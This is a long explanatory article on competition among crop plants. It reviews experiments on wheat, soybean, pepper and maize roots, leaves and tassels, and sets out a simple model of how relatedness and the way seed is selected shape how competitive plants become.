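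The four-plant example shows the reasoning behind this counterintuitive advice. When one plant has a competitiveness of 0.6 and the other three have 0.2, the competitive plant yields 1.40 and the others 0.47 each. If a breeder picks the highest-yielding plant and sows a field with its seed, each new plant yields 0.40, whereas plants grown from the seed of any of the other three would have yielded 0.80 each.

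Studies have found this pattern in real crops. Fischer and Rebetzke cite crowded, genetically mixed populations of rice, barley and wheat in which traits that helped a plant among unlike neighbours tended to lower the yield of a uniform crop. The best-known case is Jennings and de Jesus's study of rice mixtures, published in the same year as Donald's paper.

Zhu and Zhang tested the prediction with two spring wheats from the dry Gansu province of China. Monkhead is a local landrace that farmers there grew widely between about 1940 and 1970, and 92-46 is a modern variety from 2000. Each pot held four plants, in every combination from four of one variety to four of the other, with 20 pots of each combination. A nylon bag around each root system kept the roots apart but let water and nutrients pass between them. Zhu and Zhang also spaced the pots out to about a tenth of field density, so that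 the plants had plenty of light and competed mainly below ground.

In pure stands, the modern wheat produced 5.28 grams of seed per pot and Monkhead 4.40, a difference of 20%. In pots with two plants of each, the Monkhead plants produced 2.97 grams and the modern plants 2.23. Monkhead thus yielded about 35% more per plant with modern neighbours than in pure stands, while the modern wheat yielded about 16% less with Monkhead neighbours. The modern wheat also produced less than its share of the seeds in every mixture. When it made up a quarter, a half and three quarters of the plants, it produced 20%, 41% and 65% of the seeds.

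Monkhead grew more in total than the modern wheat but turned less of that growth into grain, and its roots weighed about three and a half times as much. Zhu and Zhang call this "growth redundancy", meaning growth that helps a plant take resources from its neighbours but that a uniform crop could do without. An earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues proposed the term because "weak competitor" had caused confusion.

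The experiment compared only one variety from each era, and sixty years of breeding separate the two, so it cannot establish that restraint caused the difference in yield. Zhu and Zhang call any conclusion from so small a sample tentative. They also point out that Monkhead has no awns. Awns may raise yield, and Donald included them in his model for reasons unrelated to competition, so some of the modern wheat's 20% advantage could come from its awns rather than its restraint.

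### Thirty-five wheats and a hump

A larger trial, published in 2017, avoids the problem of comparing just two varieties. Weiner and colleagues sowed 35 old and new spring wheats in China, both in pure stands and in a mixture of all 35. They measured how much each variety yielded as an individual in the mixture and as a crop on its own.

ScienceNordic's *We have bred "selfish" plants for thousands of years* reports that the best crops came from varieties with middling individual yields, which produced on average 35% more than the varieties that did best in the mixture. Plants with low individual yields also gave low yields across the field, so weaker competition was not always better.

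The theory can account for the hump, which Yang, Weiner and colleagues present in *Evolutionary Agroecology* as one of the theory's predictions. A plant may do badly in a mixture because it shows restraint, but it may also be diseased, badly suited to the site or inefficient. The formula from the four-plant example shows the difference. Suppose a group has two strong competitors with a competitiveness of 0.6 and two weak ones with 0.2, and one of the weak ones is sickly and turns its resources into only half as much grain. The average competitiveness is 0.4.

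| Plant | Competitiveness | Output in the mixed group | Output per plant in a pure stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickly weak competitor | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Healthy weak competitor | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Strong competitor | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The plant of middling strength in the mixed group makes the best crop. A breeder who followed Wiebe's advice literally would save the sickly plant and get the same yield as one who saved the strongest. The advice is sound only when the plants differ mainly in competitiveness. The same problem arises with firms, because a firm can lose a market by competing less wastefully or by being badly run, and its losses alone are not enough to tell which.

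Popular accounts of the trial simplified its results. *Evolutionary crop research* (2017), the University of Copenhagen's press release, compares a crop to a sports team that scores less when each player is rewarded for scoring. It reports that competitive varieties gave mediocre crops and less competitive ones gave larger crops, but omits that the varieties that did worst in the mixture also gave poor crops. ScienceNordic's article opens by saying that farmers could raise yields by as much as 35%, which does not follow from the trial. The 35% is the gap between the best crops and those from the most competitive varieties, and few farmers are likely to be growing the most competitive wheat available. A farmer with a good modern variety may already have most of the gain.

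The trial also compared existing varieties, which differ in many genes. The old ones are likely to be more competitive and also worse in other ways, such as their resistance to current diseases, which would widen the gap. The hump shows that success against other varieties is a poor guide to a crop's yield, but it does not measure how much a variety would gain if a breeder reduced only its competitiveness.

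### Strong competitors that also yield well

Some results go against Donald more directly. When Jensen and Federer tested the competitive ability of wheats in 1965, the highest-yielding wheat also dominated the others. Barley breeders sowed and harvested a large mixed population in bulk at the University of California, Davis, so competition among the plants helped decide which types survived. The general view was that the survivors included many well-adapted and superior plants.

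Cases like these show that high yield does not always require weak competition, but the two may still tend to go together. Some traits, such as a more efficient enzyme, help both the individual plant and the crop as a whole. If the wheats in a trial differ mainly in such traits, the best competitor will also be the best yielder. If they differ mainly in height and spread, the stronger competitors are more likely to yield less.

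Climate affects which of these happens. In a Dutch trial of 16 spring wheats, yield in large plots correlated positively with yield in single rows, where each variety had different neighbours. The correlation was weak, 0.33, with rows 21 centimetres apart and rose to 0.56 with wider spacing. Fischer and Rebetzke explain the positive relationship by the long days of a northern spring, which make wheat develop quickly and leave it little time to grow before it flowers. Yield therefore depends heavily on early vigour, which also helps a plant compete. Consistent with this, the wheats with the greatest total growth tended to yield most. Fischer and Rebetzke expect competitiveness to be a worse guide to yield at lower latitudes, where farmers sow spring wheats in autumn and the crop has longer to grow.

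The semi-dwarf wheats and rices have many of Donald's features, but the single-stemmed plant never became the normal cereal, which also counts against the full ideotype. *The role of the ideotype in future agricultural production* reports a greenhouse test of three spring wheats from the United Kingdom's recommended list. They were between 63 and 68 centimetres tall, which fits the model, but they had about four ears per plant. Even in the variety with the most upright leaves, only 40% of the leaves counted as erect. The three also differed in leaf area and number of shoots, which one would not expect if breeders were all approaching the same ideal.

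Wheat produces more side shoots when it has room, so greenhouse counts may exceed those in a dense field, but these plants can branch. This helps farmers because when frost or pests kill some seedlings, the surviving plants can fill the gaps with extra shoots. A single-stemmed wheat can't, so its yield depends more on every seed coming up. Donald's design assumes an even, dense stand, which farmers do not always get.

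Breeders had little need for the full model anyway. The British researchers note that varieties get onto the recommended list by performing well in trials, whatever their shape.

### The case for selecting without competition

The breeder Apostolos Fasoulas proposed instead to keep competition from misleading breeders by growing plants too far apart to compete and selecting those with the highest yields. His method arranges single plants in a honeycomb pattern, which lets the breeder allow for differences in the soil.

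The plants have to stand very far apart to avoid competing. Supporters of the method put the minimum spacing for cereals at about 50 centimetres, and some experiments suggest more. In South Australia, Puckridge and Donald found that wheat plants 116 centimetres tall still competed for light when they stood 38 centimetres apart, but not at 85 centimetres. The wider spacing gives about 1.4 plants per square metre, while an ordinary wheat crop may have 200.

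Two wheat studies that used honeycombs with a metre between plants reported strong correlations between single-plant yield and plot yield. These results conflict with Donald's first prediction and with the weak correlation at CIMMYT. The plants were variants from within released varieties, so they may have differed much less in height and spread than the 36 CIMMYT wheats. Fischer and Rebetzke consider such strong correlations unusual in wheat.

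Tony Fischer, who worked on the CIMMYT trial, was at first sceptical. In 1978 he objected that a plant without neighbours still competes in a sense, because it does best by filling as much empty space as it can. That favours tall, late wheats with floppy leaves and spreading shoots, the plants Donald wanted to avoid. Removing the neighbours would therefore leave much of the bias towards competitive plants in place.

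By 2020 Fischer thought the method was worth reconsidering. *Breeding wheat for increased potential yield* (2020) cites evidence from irrigated, very well managed fields in north-west Mexico that wheat can reach its maximum yield per hectare with as few as 20 plants per square metre if a machine spaces the seeds evenly. If farmers sowed at that density, a breeder selecting at 1.4 plants per square metre would have to predict performance at 14 times the selection density instead of more than 100 times, and the ranking of the varieties would be less likely to change. Farmers would have to control weeds on the open ground, which Fischer considers manageable.

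This is an argument about Donald's first premise. Where farmers can sow thinly without losing yield, plants crowd each other less, so being a weak competitor should matter less. Some competition would remain, because wheat plants stop competing for light only below about four per square metre, and most farmers still sow much more densely.

According to *Breeding wheat for increased potential yield*, there is no definitive proof that either Donald's or Fasoulas's idea helps in breeding for yield, and most wheat breeders have taken a middle course by measuring yield in plots as early as they can. This has worked, though yields are now improving more slowly. Fischer and Rebetzke call the honeycomb elegant but complicated, and say that it takes up a lot of land and has become rare.

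### Looking among the traits that natural selection eliminated

In 2003 Denison, Kiers and West generalized the case for weak competitors into a rule about where breeders should look for improvements. If a simple change, such as making more of an enzyme, helped the individual plant and had no drawback, wild plants would probably have it already. Breeders should therefore expect most further gains to come from changes that natural selection eliminated because they had a drawback.

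A change that harmed the ancestors of crops can still be useful on a farm, for either of two reasons. Farm conditions may differ from those in which the ancestors evolved, so that a former weakness no longer matters. Or the change may make each plant compete less well with its neighbours but raise the output of the whole stand, as a shorter stem does. In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Denison calls some of the traits that natural selection eliminated "low-hanging fruit" for breeders.

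Most variants that natural selection eliminated would not be useful to breeders. Denison stresses that many died out for reasons that still apply, and gives the example of rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis. Most changes to it would reduce photosynthesis and therefore the yield of a modern crop. agro.biodiver.se's *Darwinian Agriculture* (2012), a review of Denison's book, summarizes his answer to how often people can improve on natural selection as "not often".

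Based on this rule, Weiner suggests that breeders ask whether any proposed change would improve an individual plant's performance under field conditions. If so, Weiner expects the project to fail. Otherwise, the project may be more promising, but the breeder must still check the yield of the whole field, since disease also makes an individual plant perform worse.

Critics can reply that natural selection can miss useful changes that require several new genes at once or pass through intermediate stages worse than the starting point. Weiner accepts that such barriers exist, and cites the complex cell, which apparently arose from a union of simpler cells only once. But he thinks they are unlikely to have held back photosynthesis. All photosynthetic organisms use the same basic reactions to capture light, and he takes this as a sign that evolution converged on the best solution. This is one of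 the weaker steps in his argument, because organisms that inherited the reactions from a common ancestor would also share them, whether or not anything better was possible.

One example of the dispute is photorespiration, a reaction that wastes much of the energy a leaf has just captured. Some plants largely avoid it through an extra set of reactions called the C4 pathway. Weiner argues that C4 must also have disadvantages, or all plants would use it. In a 2019 experiment, researchers gave plants without C4 new pathways that bypass photorespiration, and Weiner acknowledges that one line grew faster early on. He points out that no one had yet shown a higher crop yield, and that the researchers never asked why the bypass had not evolved. The question is fair, but the reason may be that the right combination of genes never came together in one plant, not that the bypass has a hidden disadvantage.

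Another objection is that fields have more nutrients than the places where wild plants evolved, and the air now holds more carbon dioxide. Weiner replies that weeds live in the same fields and show no sign of new basic processes. He adds that plants have met higher levels of carbon dioxide before, in the geological past and near natural sources of the gas, without changing how photosynthesis works. The evidence from weeds is limited because heavily fertilised fields are very recent by evolutionary standards.

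The University of Hohenheim's *How to breed crops* raises a doubt about the theory's name. Breeding plants for the good of the group looks like the opposite of Darwinian selection, which has rarely if ever produced such plants in the wild. This is true, but it does not weaken the practical advice, which directs breeders to these traits because natural selection seldom favours them. Weiner also anticipates the complaint that the dispute is only about the word "improvement", and answers that the word affects what researchers look for. Researchers trying to breed a better plant tend not to consider traits that benefit the field at the individual plant's expense.

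The most serious evidence against Weiner's version comes from recent breeding. He applies the argument to every attempt to increase crops' total growth, and expects gains to come instead from a better division of growth. Fischer and Rebetzke cite studies of British winter wheats and Mexican spring wheats in which recent yield gains came with greater total growth, with or without a higher harvest index. Higher-yielding wheats also tend to have more open stomata, the pores through which a leaf takes in carbon dioxide and loses water. In trials in Mexico, researchers ranked lines from five wheat crosses by several measures related to the stomata. For each measure, the best and worst quarters differed in yield by 5% to 8% of the average.

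This correlation does not prove that open stomata cause the higher yields. If they do, the result still fits the broader rule of Denison, Kiers and West. Open stomata are dangerous for a wild plant that may run out of water, so natural selection would have held the trait back, but irrigation makes it much less risky for wheat. The result fits Weiner's question less well, because more open stomata would probably help the individual plant in an irrigated field too. A breeder who followed his advice would therefore have passed over a trait that has accompanied some of the recent gains.

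## Roots, leaves and tassels: competition in traits other than height

Cereals compete for water and nitrogen as well as light. A plant growing alone gains little by adding roots where it already has plenty, because the new roots mostly take up what the old ones would have reached a little later. When a neighbour shares the soil, the new roots also take some of what the neighbour would have got. The plant gains, but the two plants together get hardly any more than before. Each plant therefore does best by growing more roots than the crop needs, which leaves it less to put into grain.

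The same rivalry may keep plants drawing water in the afternoon, even though a leaf captures more carbon per unit of water in the humid morning. *'Darwinian Agriculture' explains how evolution can improve agriculture* (2012) summarises Denison's argument that a plant that stopped drawing water after midday would leave the water it saved to a neighbour.

### Soybeans that share their soil

In *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001) tested this reasoning on soybeans in a glasshouse. Some plants each had their own soil. Others grew in pairs that shared twice the soil and nutrients, so the supply per plant was the same. The plants that shared grew 85% more root and produced less seed.

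| Average per plant | Own soil | Shared soil |
|---|---|---|
| Pods | 8.70 | 7.66 |
| Seeds per pod | 1.87 | 1.72 |
| Weight of one seed | 0.205 g | 0.195 g |
| Seed weight (product of the three) | 3.3 g | 2.6 g |

The plants with their own soil produced about 30% more seed. Total plant weight did not differ between the two groups, so sharing soil changed how the soybeans divided their growth.

The experiment followed from a model that the ecologist Ciro Cabal reconstructs in *Root tragedy of the commons* (2022). In slightly different notation, each plant's net gain is

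(r / R) × H(R) − C(r)

Here r is the amount of root the plant itself has, R is the total amount of root in the soil it can reach, H(R) is what all those roots take up together, and C(r) is what the plant puts into its own roots. Total uptake levels off as R rises, because the soil holds only so much. In soil already full of roots, a plant that adds more hardly raises total uptake, but it still raises its own share of the uptake, r/R.

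Cabal works through a case with ten plants and a fixed amount of soil. When each plant has its own compartment, the net gain per plant is 0.34 in the model's units. It falls to 0.23 when the plants share in pairs and to 0.20 when all ten share, so most of the loss comes from adding the first neighbour.

### The objection about pot size

In the shared containers, each soybean could send its roots through twice as much soil, and that extra room alone may have made it grow more root. Soil volume can have a large effect. *Environmental strigolactone drives early growth responses to neighboring plants and soil volume* describes pea plants that grew equally close together in either 500 or 2,000 millilitres of soil. The larger volume increased the number of branches 2.6 times and the weight of the shoots 2.2 times.

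Semchenko, Hutchings and John (2007), in *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition*, tested the objection by growing oats in pairs, with a plastic wall, a mesh or nothing between the two plants in each pot. Some pots also contained activated carbon, which absorbs the chemicals that roots release. The oats did equally well with and without a competitor's roots, except in the pots with carbon, where divided plants did better than those that shared. Semchenko and colleagues suggest that roots in a small space inhibit their own growth through these chemicals, and that roots in a larger, shared space end up in inefficient places. Together these effects could produce results like those for soybeans without any response to a rival.

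Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower*, returned to soybeans and gave every plant 4.5 litres of soil. They separated neighbouring plants with either a plastic film, which blocked all contact below ground, or a fine nylon mesh, which kept the roots apart but let water and nutrients through. The soybeans produced as much root and seed with the mesh as with the film. Sunflowers grew less overall with the mesh, and their roots were, if anything, lighter. Chen and colleagues conclude that the extra room could explain at least part of the root growth in the 2001 experiment.

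Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two plants shared nutrients only in part through the mesh, because nutrients move slowly through soil. Cabal goes further and argues that two similar plants take up nutrients from their halves of the pot at the same rate, so there is no difference in concentration to drive nutrients across. On this view, a mesh experiment tests whether plants react to chemical signals from a neighbour and provides little evidence about competition for nutrients.

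Cabal also defends the original soybean design. A field contains a fixed amount of soil, so what matters is the plants' total root growth and total seed yield. The soybeans that shared soil grew far more root and produced less seed. This is good evidence that the extra root was wasteful, but it doesn't explain why the plants grew it. If the smaller containers restricted root growth, then part of the 30% difference came from the container walls. Farmers cannot wall off each plant, so the figure is a poor guide to what breeders could gain.

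### How close the neighbour is

The distance between plants may explain some of the conflicting results. Cabal, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020), in *The exploitative segregation of plant roots*, added space to the model. A root far from the stem takes more energy to use, because the plant has to carry water and nutrients further. A plant with a neighbour therefore does best by packing roots near its own stem and growing fewer near the neighbour's. The model predicts that plants very close together grow more root in total than a solitary plant would, while plants further apart grow less.

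The researchers tested this on pepper plants in a greenhouse in Madrid, growing them singly and in pairs and then dyeing the roots to see which belonged to which plant. Peppers with a neighbour grew more root close to the stem and did not reach as far sideways, as the model had predicted. But the experiment showed no tragedy of the commons. According to Princeton University's *How plants compete for underground real estate affects climate change*, peppers with a neighbour did not differ from solitary plants in total root weight, in the balance of root and shoot, or in the number of seeds.

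Wheat grows much more densely than most garden vegetables. At 250 plants per square metre, each plant has about 40 square centimetres of ground, an area roughly 6 centimetres across. If the model is right, wheat is likely to grow too much root, but the pepper results cannot confirm this.

### Whether breeding has reduced wheat's roots

These pot experiments test whether a plant grows extra root in response to a neighbour. But a wheat plant might grow a large root system even without neighbours, because its ancestors nearly always had them. An experiment like the one on soybeans would miss this waste, since the surplus root would be there in both treatments, but comparing old and new varieties can reveal it.

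In *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars Support Predictions*, Zhu, Weiner and colleagues (2022) grew eight spring wheats in Gansu, ranging from landraces that predate 1949 to a variety released in 2008. They sowed them at the local standard of 256 plants per square metre and at half that density. They weighed the growth above ground and took soil cores a metre deep to weigh the roots.

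Newer varieties had less root at both densities (correlations with year of release of −0.91 and −0.87). Above ground, newer wheats grew more than older ones at the standard density (0.93) but less at half that density (−0.76). This matches Donald's expectation that plants suited to a crowd make poor use of empty space. Zhu, Weiner and colleagues cite a study by Aziz and colleagues in which five decades of selection for yield also reduced the roots of Australian wheats. Newer varieties had less root length in a given volume of soil but took up more nitrogen per unit of root length.

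A second field trial compared one of the landraces, apparently the Monkhead that Zhu and Zhang had grown, with a modern wheat from 1997. The two have similar heights and shoot shapes, so an advantage in a mixture would probably not come from overtopping. In pure stands, the modern wheat produced more grain. In an equal mixture, with half as many plants of each, the landrace produced 73% of its pure-stand yield and the modern wheat only 30%. Each landrace plant therefore yielded about 47% more than in a pure stand, and each modern plant about 41% less. The modern plants had about three side shoots each in a pure stand but only 1.5 beside the landrace, whose plants had five.

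The trial shows that a wheat can compete strongly without being tall. It does not show how much of the landrace's advantage came from its roots, because its extra side shoots would also have taken light and space.

Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Does a tragedy of the commons due to individual competition arise*, reached a different conclusion about roots. They grew Monkhead and the modern wheat 92-46 in pots, two plants of one variety to a pot, with 20 pots for each combination of variety, divider and fertiliser level. Monkhead had heavier roots, as in earlier work. But Monkhead plants were also bigger, and plants of different sizes often divide their growth differently. When the researchers compared root weight with the weight of the whole plant, they found the same relationship in both varieties. The modern wheat put less growth into stems, leaves and side shoots, and produced about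 as much seed as Monkhead from a smaller plant.

The varieties also responded differently to fertiliser. When it had more nutrients, Monkhead put a larger share of its growth into stems and leaves and a smaller share into seed, while the modern wheat's share of seed stayed the same. This may be one reason, besides their tendency to fall over, that older varieties gain so little from heavy fertilising.

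Zhu, Xiang and colleagues suspect that earlier studies exaggerated the surplus of root in old varieties by ignoring plant size. That is a fair criticism of studies that compare simple ratios of root to shoot, but it cannot account for the results of the field trial of eight wheats. At the standard density, the newer wheats were heavier above ground but had less root. If root weight depended only on plant size, they would have had more. The pot experiment compared only one old variety with one new one, so its researchers call their conclusions tentative. The field trial had more varieties but only three plots of each at each density. Breeding in Gansu probably reduced the amount of root in a crop of wheat, but it is unclear how much of the gain in yield came from that reduction.

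The two groups also disagree about whether wheat responds to a neighbour's roots. In a greenhouse experiment by Zhu, Weiner and colleagues, Monkhead plants at the lowest density grew about 26% less root and 33% more shoot behind plastic film than behind mesh. The modern wheat reacted in the same way but less strongly, and the difference shrank as the pots became more crowded. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues used similar dividers and found almost no effect. Only 4 of their 24 comparisons showed a difference, and all four differences were small and occurred at low fertility. Their estimate is probably closer to the truth, because they had 20 pots for each treatment, while the other group had three for each pure stand.

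It also agrees better with work on related crops. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues cite an analysis of 14 papers in which most of the species that overproduced roots beside a neighbour were in the bean family. The rices, maizes and oat did not overproduce roots. In *Wheat root length and not branching is altered*, the zone of branched root was 3.0 centimetres long in wheat seedlings grown beside another wheat and 4.2 centimetres in seedlings grown alone. If cereals waste growth below ground, it is probably mainly by growing a large root system from the start, which breeders can reduce without changing how the plant senses its neighbours.

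### When a larger root system still pays

A smaller root system is not always better for the field. Roots that take up topsoil water faster add nothing to the total the plants share, but roots that reach water below the rest of the crop may add a great deal. If every plant had these deeper roots, the field would use water that would otherwise still be in the ground at harvest, and nitrate that rain would otherwise have washed out of reach. A deep root can therefore be more like Denison's more efficient enzyme than like a longer stem, provided there is water at depth and the root adds more grain than the plant loses by growing it.

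The wheat trials do not establish where that point lies, because they measured the weight of whole root systems and did not test deep and shallow roots separately. They do show that dry conditions alone do not justify a large root system. The Gansu site averages only 168 millimetres of rain in the growing season, yet the newer wheats there grew more above ground with less root.

### Upright leaves in maize

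American farmers planted about 30,000 maize plants per hectare in the 1930s and now plant more than 80,000. Breeders tested new hybrids at these rising densities and kept those that gave the most grain per plot. These hybrids had more upright leaves and smaller tassels, the male flowers at the top of the plant. Both changes seem to make the plants compete less with their neighbors, although breeders were selecting for yield.

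As in wheat, upright leaves let more light through to whatever grows below them. In a uniform maize crop, that light reaches the plant's own lower leaves and those of identical neighbours, so no rival type benefits. The shift to upright leaves sped up in the 1960s, when farmers were adopting single-cross hybrids, whose plants are nearly identical. The timing fits the theory but does not prove it, because planting densities were also rising.

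In *Maize Leaf Angle Genetic Gain is Slowing Down in the Last Decades* (2023), Elli, Edwards and colleagues measured 78 hybrids released between 1980 and 2020 at eight sites and seasons in the US Corn Belt. The newer hybrids had leaves 6 degrees more upright on average, and the change was fastest in the uppermost leaf. Breeding accounted for the change at the top of the plant, where a leaf shades the most. In the middle, breeding and denser planting contributed about equally. Maize holds its leaves more upright when crowded, so some of the change in farmers' fields is a response to crowding rather than the result of selection.

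The trend has slowed in recent decades, and Elli and colleagues suggest that leaf angle may be close to its best value. Leaves can presumably become too upright, just as stems can become too short, since a crop of nearly vertical leaves would let light fall on bare soil. Yields have continued to rise, so maize breeders must be finding gains in other traits.

Upright leaves were partly the result of deliberate selection. By the 1970s researchers were choosing maize lines by eye for leaf angle and testing whether it raised yield. Pepper, Pearce and Mock (1977), in *Leaf Orientation and Yield of Maize*, describe the results as variable. But they measured how a crop captures light, not how its plants compete.

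Maize grown for animal feed changed differently. Farmers harvest the whole plant, so stem and leaf growth that would be surplus in a grain crop counts as yield. *Yield Progress in Forage Maize in NW Europe* reports that newer hybrids have longer leaves than older ones, and about 16 of them instead of 14. The larger leaf area catches more light, which together with warmer weather helped to raise yields.

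### Small tassels and hot weather

Tassels are an especially clear case of competition that doesn't benefit the field as a whole. A plant that sheds more pollen fathers more of the kernels around it, but it makes no difference to the farmer which plant is the father. Once there is enough pollen for every kernel, producing more only diverts growth from the rest of the plant, and a large tassel also shades the leaves beneath it.

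Zhang, Dong and colleagues grew 323 maize lines from different periods of Chinese and American breeding for *Maize breeding for smaller tassels threatens yield under a warming climate* (2024). The newest lines had up to 38% fewer spikelets, the parts of the tassel that hold the pollen. They also yielded more grain, but the researchers attribute this to better ears and better timing between pollen and silks, so the resources saved on tassels explain at most part of the increase.

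The smaller tassels were a disadvantage in hot weather. Heat reduces both the amount of pollen a plant sheds and the share of it that works. For each extra degree during flowering, the proportion of flowers that set seed fell by 12.8% in the newest Chinese lines, compared with 9.2% in the oldest. The American lines showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues also cut branches off the tassels of a widely grown hybrid. Halving the tassel from about 1,400 spikelets to 700 did no harm even in heat, but cutting it to 550 or 300 reduced seed set once daily highs passed 32°C. Modern Chinese lines average about 550 spikelets and modern American lines about 480. The researchers estimate that small tassels are unsuitable for nearly a quarter of the world's maize area.

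The cutting experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of old and new lines, because it changed only the tassel. It also shows a danger in removing competitive traits. Competition between plants had produced more pollen than a field needs in an ordinary year, but the surplus protected the harvest in a hot one. Breeders who judged plots in mild summers would have seen the surplus only as waste. A regulator trying to reduce wasteful competition among firms could make a similar mistake, for instance by treating spare capacity as waste because it sits idle in normal times.

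### Whether competition moved to other traits

After breeders shortened the stem, plants could in principle have kept competing by growing larger roots, more side shoots or a wider spread of leaves. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, for example by growing short wheats in mixtures for many generations and measuring whether their roots or side shoots increased.

The indirect evidence mostly counts against the idea that competition shifted from height to other traits. In the Gansu trials, newer wheats had less root and fewer side shoots. Maize leaves became more upright while tassels shrank. In Richards's trials in Australia, short wheats had less leaf area than tall ones. Flintham and Gale weighed only the parts above ground, so they could have missed growth moving into the roots. But moderate shortening barely reduced the total weight above ground, so little growth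 can have moved into the roots unless the shorter plants also grew more in total.

Two observations fit better with a shift in competition from height to other traits. Short wheats with the *Rht4* gene grew more ear-bearing stems than their tall counterparts and did not turn the resources saved on height into grain. The extra stems seem to be a side effect of the gene, since nobody had selected those plants for success against neighbours. Zhang and colleagues also list greater root mass among the changes that came with higher maize yields. That observation alone does not show whether heavier roots take more from neighbours, hold up a crowded crop or reach more water.

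The way breeders selected plants probably explains why competition did not shift from height to other traits. They compared whole plots, where surplus growth in any part of the plant lowers yield, so a variety gains nothing by replacing a long stem with an oversized root system. If breeders had instead set a maximum height and saved seed from the most successful individuals in a mixed field, they would have selected the plants that competed best by other means, and competition could have shifted to those traits. A rule that caps one kind of spending by rival firms but lets them compete in everything else is closer to that height limit than to selection by plot yield.

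## Selecting individuals, selecting groups, and the role of relatedness

Breeders who want plants that compete less can select those with a visible trait, such as a short stem. They can also compare whole plots and keep seed from those that yield most, or remove the plants that crowd others in a mixed population. These methods require different knowledge, and how well each works depends on how closely the plants in a plot resemble one another.

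### What the breeder has to know

Selecting on a visible trait works only if the breeder already knows which trait lets a plant take resources from its neighbours and how far to reduce it. Height is a simple case because it is easy to measure and short parents have short offspring, but roots are much harder. Wuest and colleagues point out that breeders often cannot tell which differences between plants affect the yield of a dense crop, especially differences below ground. Even knowing the right traits may not be enough, since breeders have struggled to combine all the features of Donald's ideotype in one plant.

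A breeder who compares plots only has to weigh the grain, because any inherited change that raises a plot's yield makes that plot more likely to be selected. Weiner gives an example from western China, where old wheat landraces had highly branched roots that spread sideways near the surface. Newer varieties have less branched, more vertical roots, which compete less for surface water and reach deeper water. Breeders selecting for yield could favour such roots without seeing them.

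The drawback of selecting groups is that it takes a lot of land, seed and time. Weiner's open questions include how breeders could do it without thousands of plots, and Biernaskie notes that progress this way in maize took decades.

*Farming plant cooperation in crops* (Montazeaud, Rousset and colleagues, 2020) reports that breeders still control height mainly by eliminating tall plants early in a breeding programme. This method selects against a visible trait, so the breeder again has to recognise what makes a plant a strong competitor. A breeder who removed the largest or most productive plants would also lose some that were more efficient and whose offspring would have raised the yield of the whole field.

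Poultry breeders have tried something similar with hens that peck at other hens' feathers, a habit that can lead to cannibalism. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which researchers counted bouts of pecking and bred from the birds that pecked least. Pecking fell significantly within three generations. But watching individual birds takes too long for a commercial breeder, and selecting only against peckers ignores inherited differences in how likely a hen is to be killed by others.

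In practice, plant breeders combine individual and group selection. Fréville and colleagues describe the pedigree method, in use since the late nineteenth century, in which breeders first select single plants and later compare the groups descended from them. Each group becomes more uniform with every generation, which makes comparisons between groups more informative.

### Why relatedness determines how hard plants compete

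The formula from the four-plant example, (x / y) × (1 − y), shows why uniformity matters. Here x is a plant's own competitiveness and y is its group's average. Suppose every plant has the same competitiveness, z, until a mutation makes one slightly more competitive.

If the group average stayed the same, the plant would take a larger share. Its gain from competing would be an increase in output of (1 − z)/z for each unit of extra competitiveness.

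But the group's average competitiveness also rises, which lowers the plant's output by 1/z for each unit of increase. How much the average rises depends on relatedness, the degree to which a plant's neighbours share its heritable traits, compared with the population average. Biernaskie uses a version, R, that counts the plant as a member of its own group. If a plant is one unit more competitive than the population average, its group is on average R units more competitive, and this rise in the group average lowers the plant's output by R/z.

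Natural selection favours more competitive plants as long as the gain exceeds the cost:

(1 − z)/z > R/z

Multiplying both sides by z leaves 1 − z > R. Competitiveness therefore rises while z is below 1 − R, falls while it is above, and settles at

z = 1 − R

In a group of four unrelated plants, each plant makes up a quarter of its own group, so R is 1/4 and competitiveness settles at 0.75, the end point mentioned earlier. In a pure stand, R is 1 and competitiveness settles at zero. When all plants are equally competitive, each produces 1 − z, which equals R at the end point, so relatedness is also the share of the maximum output that the group achieves.

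| Group | Relatedness, R | Competitiveness settles at | Share of maximum output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated plants | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Four unrelated plants | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Four full siblings | 0.625 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Pure stand | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The row for siblings uses the standard relatedness of 0.5 between full siblings. Each plant has a relatedness of 1 to itself and 0.5 to each of the other three, so the average across the four is 0.625.

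Suppose all plants have a competitiveness of 0.2 except one mutant, which has 0.21. Its larger share adds about 0.04 to its output. If its three neighbours are unrelated, the higher group average reduces its output by about 0.0125, so it gains overall and the mutation spreads. In a pure stand of mutants, all four plants have 0.21 and the reduction is 0.05. Each mutant then produces slightly less than a plant in a stand without the mutation, so the mutation dies out.

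None of this requires plants to recognise their relatives. A dwarf wheat is short whatever grows beside it, and relatedness matters only because it determines which plants a tall neighbour harms. *Preferential helping to relatives* describes an experiment that tested for a direct response to relatives and found none. Plants in groups of relatives averaged 126 centimetres in height and yielded 318 seeds, compared with 125 centimetres and 308 seeds among non-relatives. Neither difference was statistically significant.

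Besides a dense stand, constant group size and a straight-line loss of productivity, the result requires that competitiveness be heritable and that each mutation change it only slightly. The population must also contain many groups that differ. If the same genotype fills every plot, there are no differences to select, so the zero for pure stands applies to a population with many plots and a different genotype in each.

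Biernaskie's assumption about seed dispersal matters because without dispersal, the extra seedlings from a productive group of relatives would crowd one another and cancel much of the benefit. In farming and breeding, people can disperse the seed by harvesting it and sowing it elsewhere.

### Fields that compete with one another

Montazeaud and colleagues simulated fields of cereals in which taller plants shade their neighbours, to test how much the handling of seed matters. They compared three ways of sowing the next generation: each field with its own seed, every field with seed pooled from all of them, or every field with seed from the most productive one.

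In one set of simulations, the farm had five fields of 200 plants, and each field's plants descended from two seeds chosen from the previous harvest. After 20 generations, yield had fallen by 5% where each field kept its own seed, but had risen by 15% with pooled seed and by 110% with seed from the best field. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the percentages, which do not predict what a breeder would achieve. One reason is that the model gives one plant in ten a mutation of 5 centimetres in every generation.

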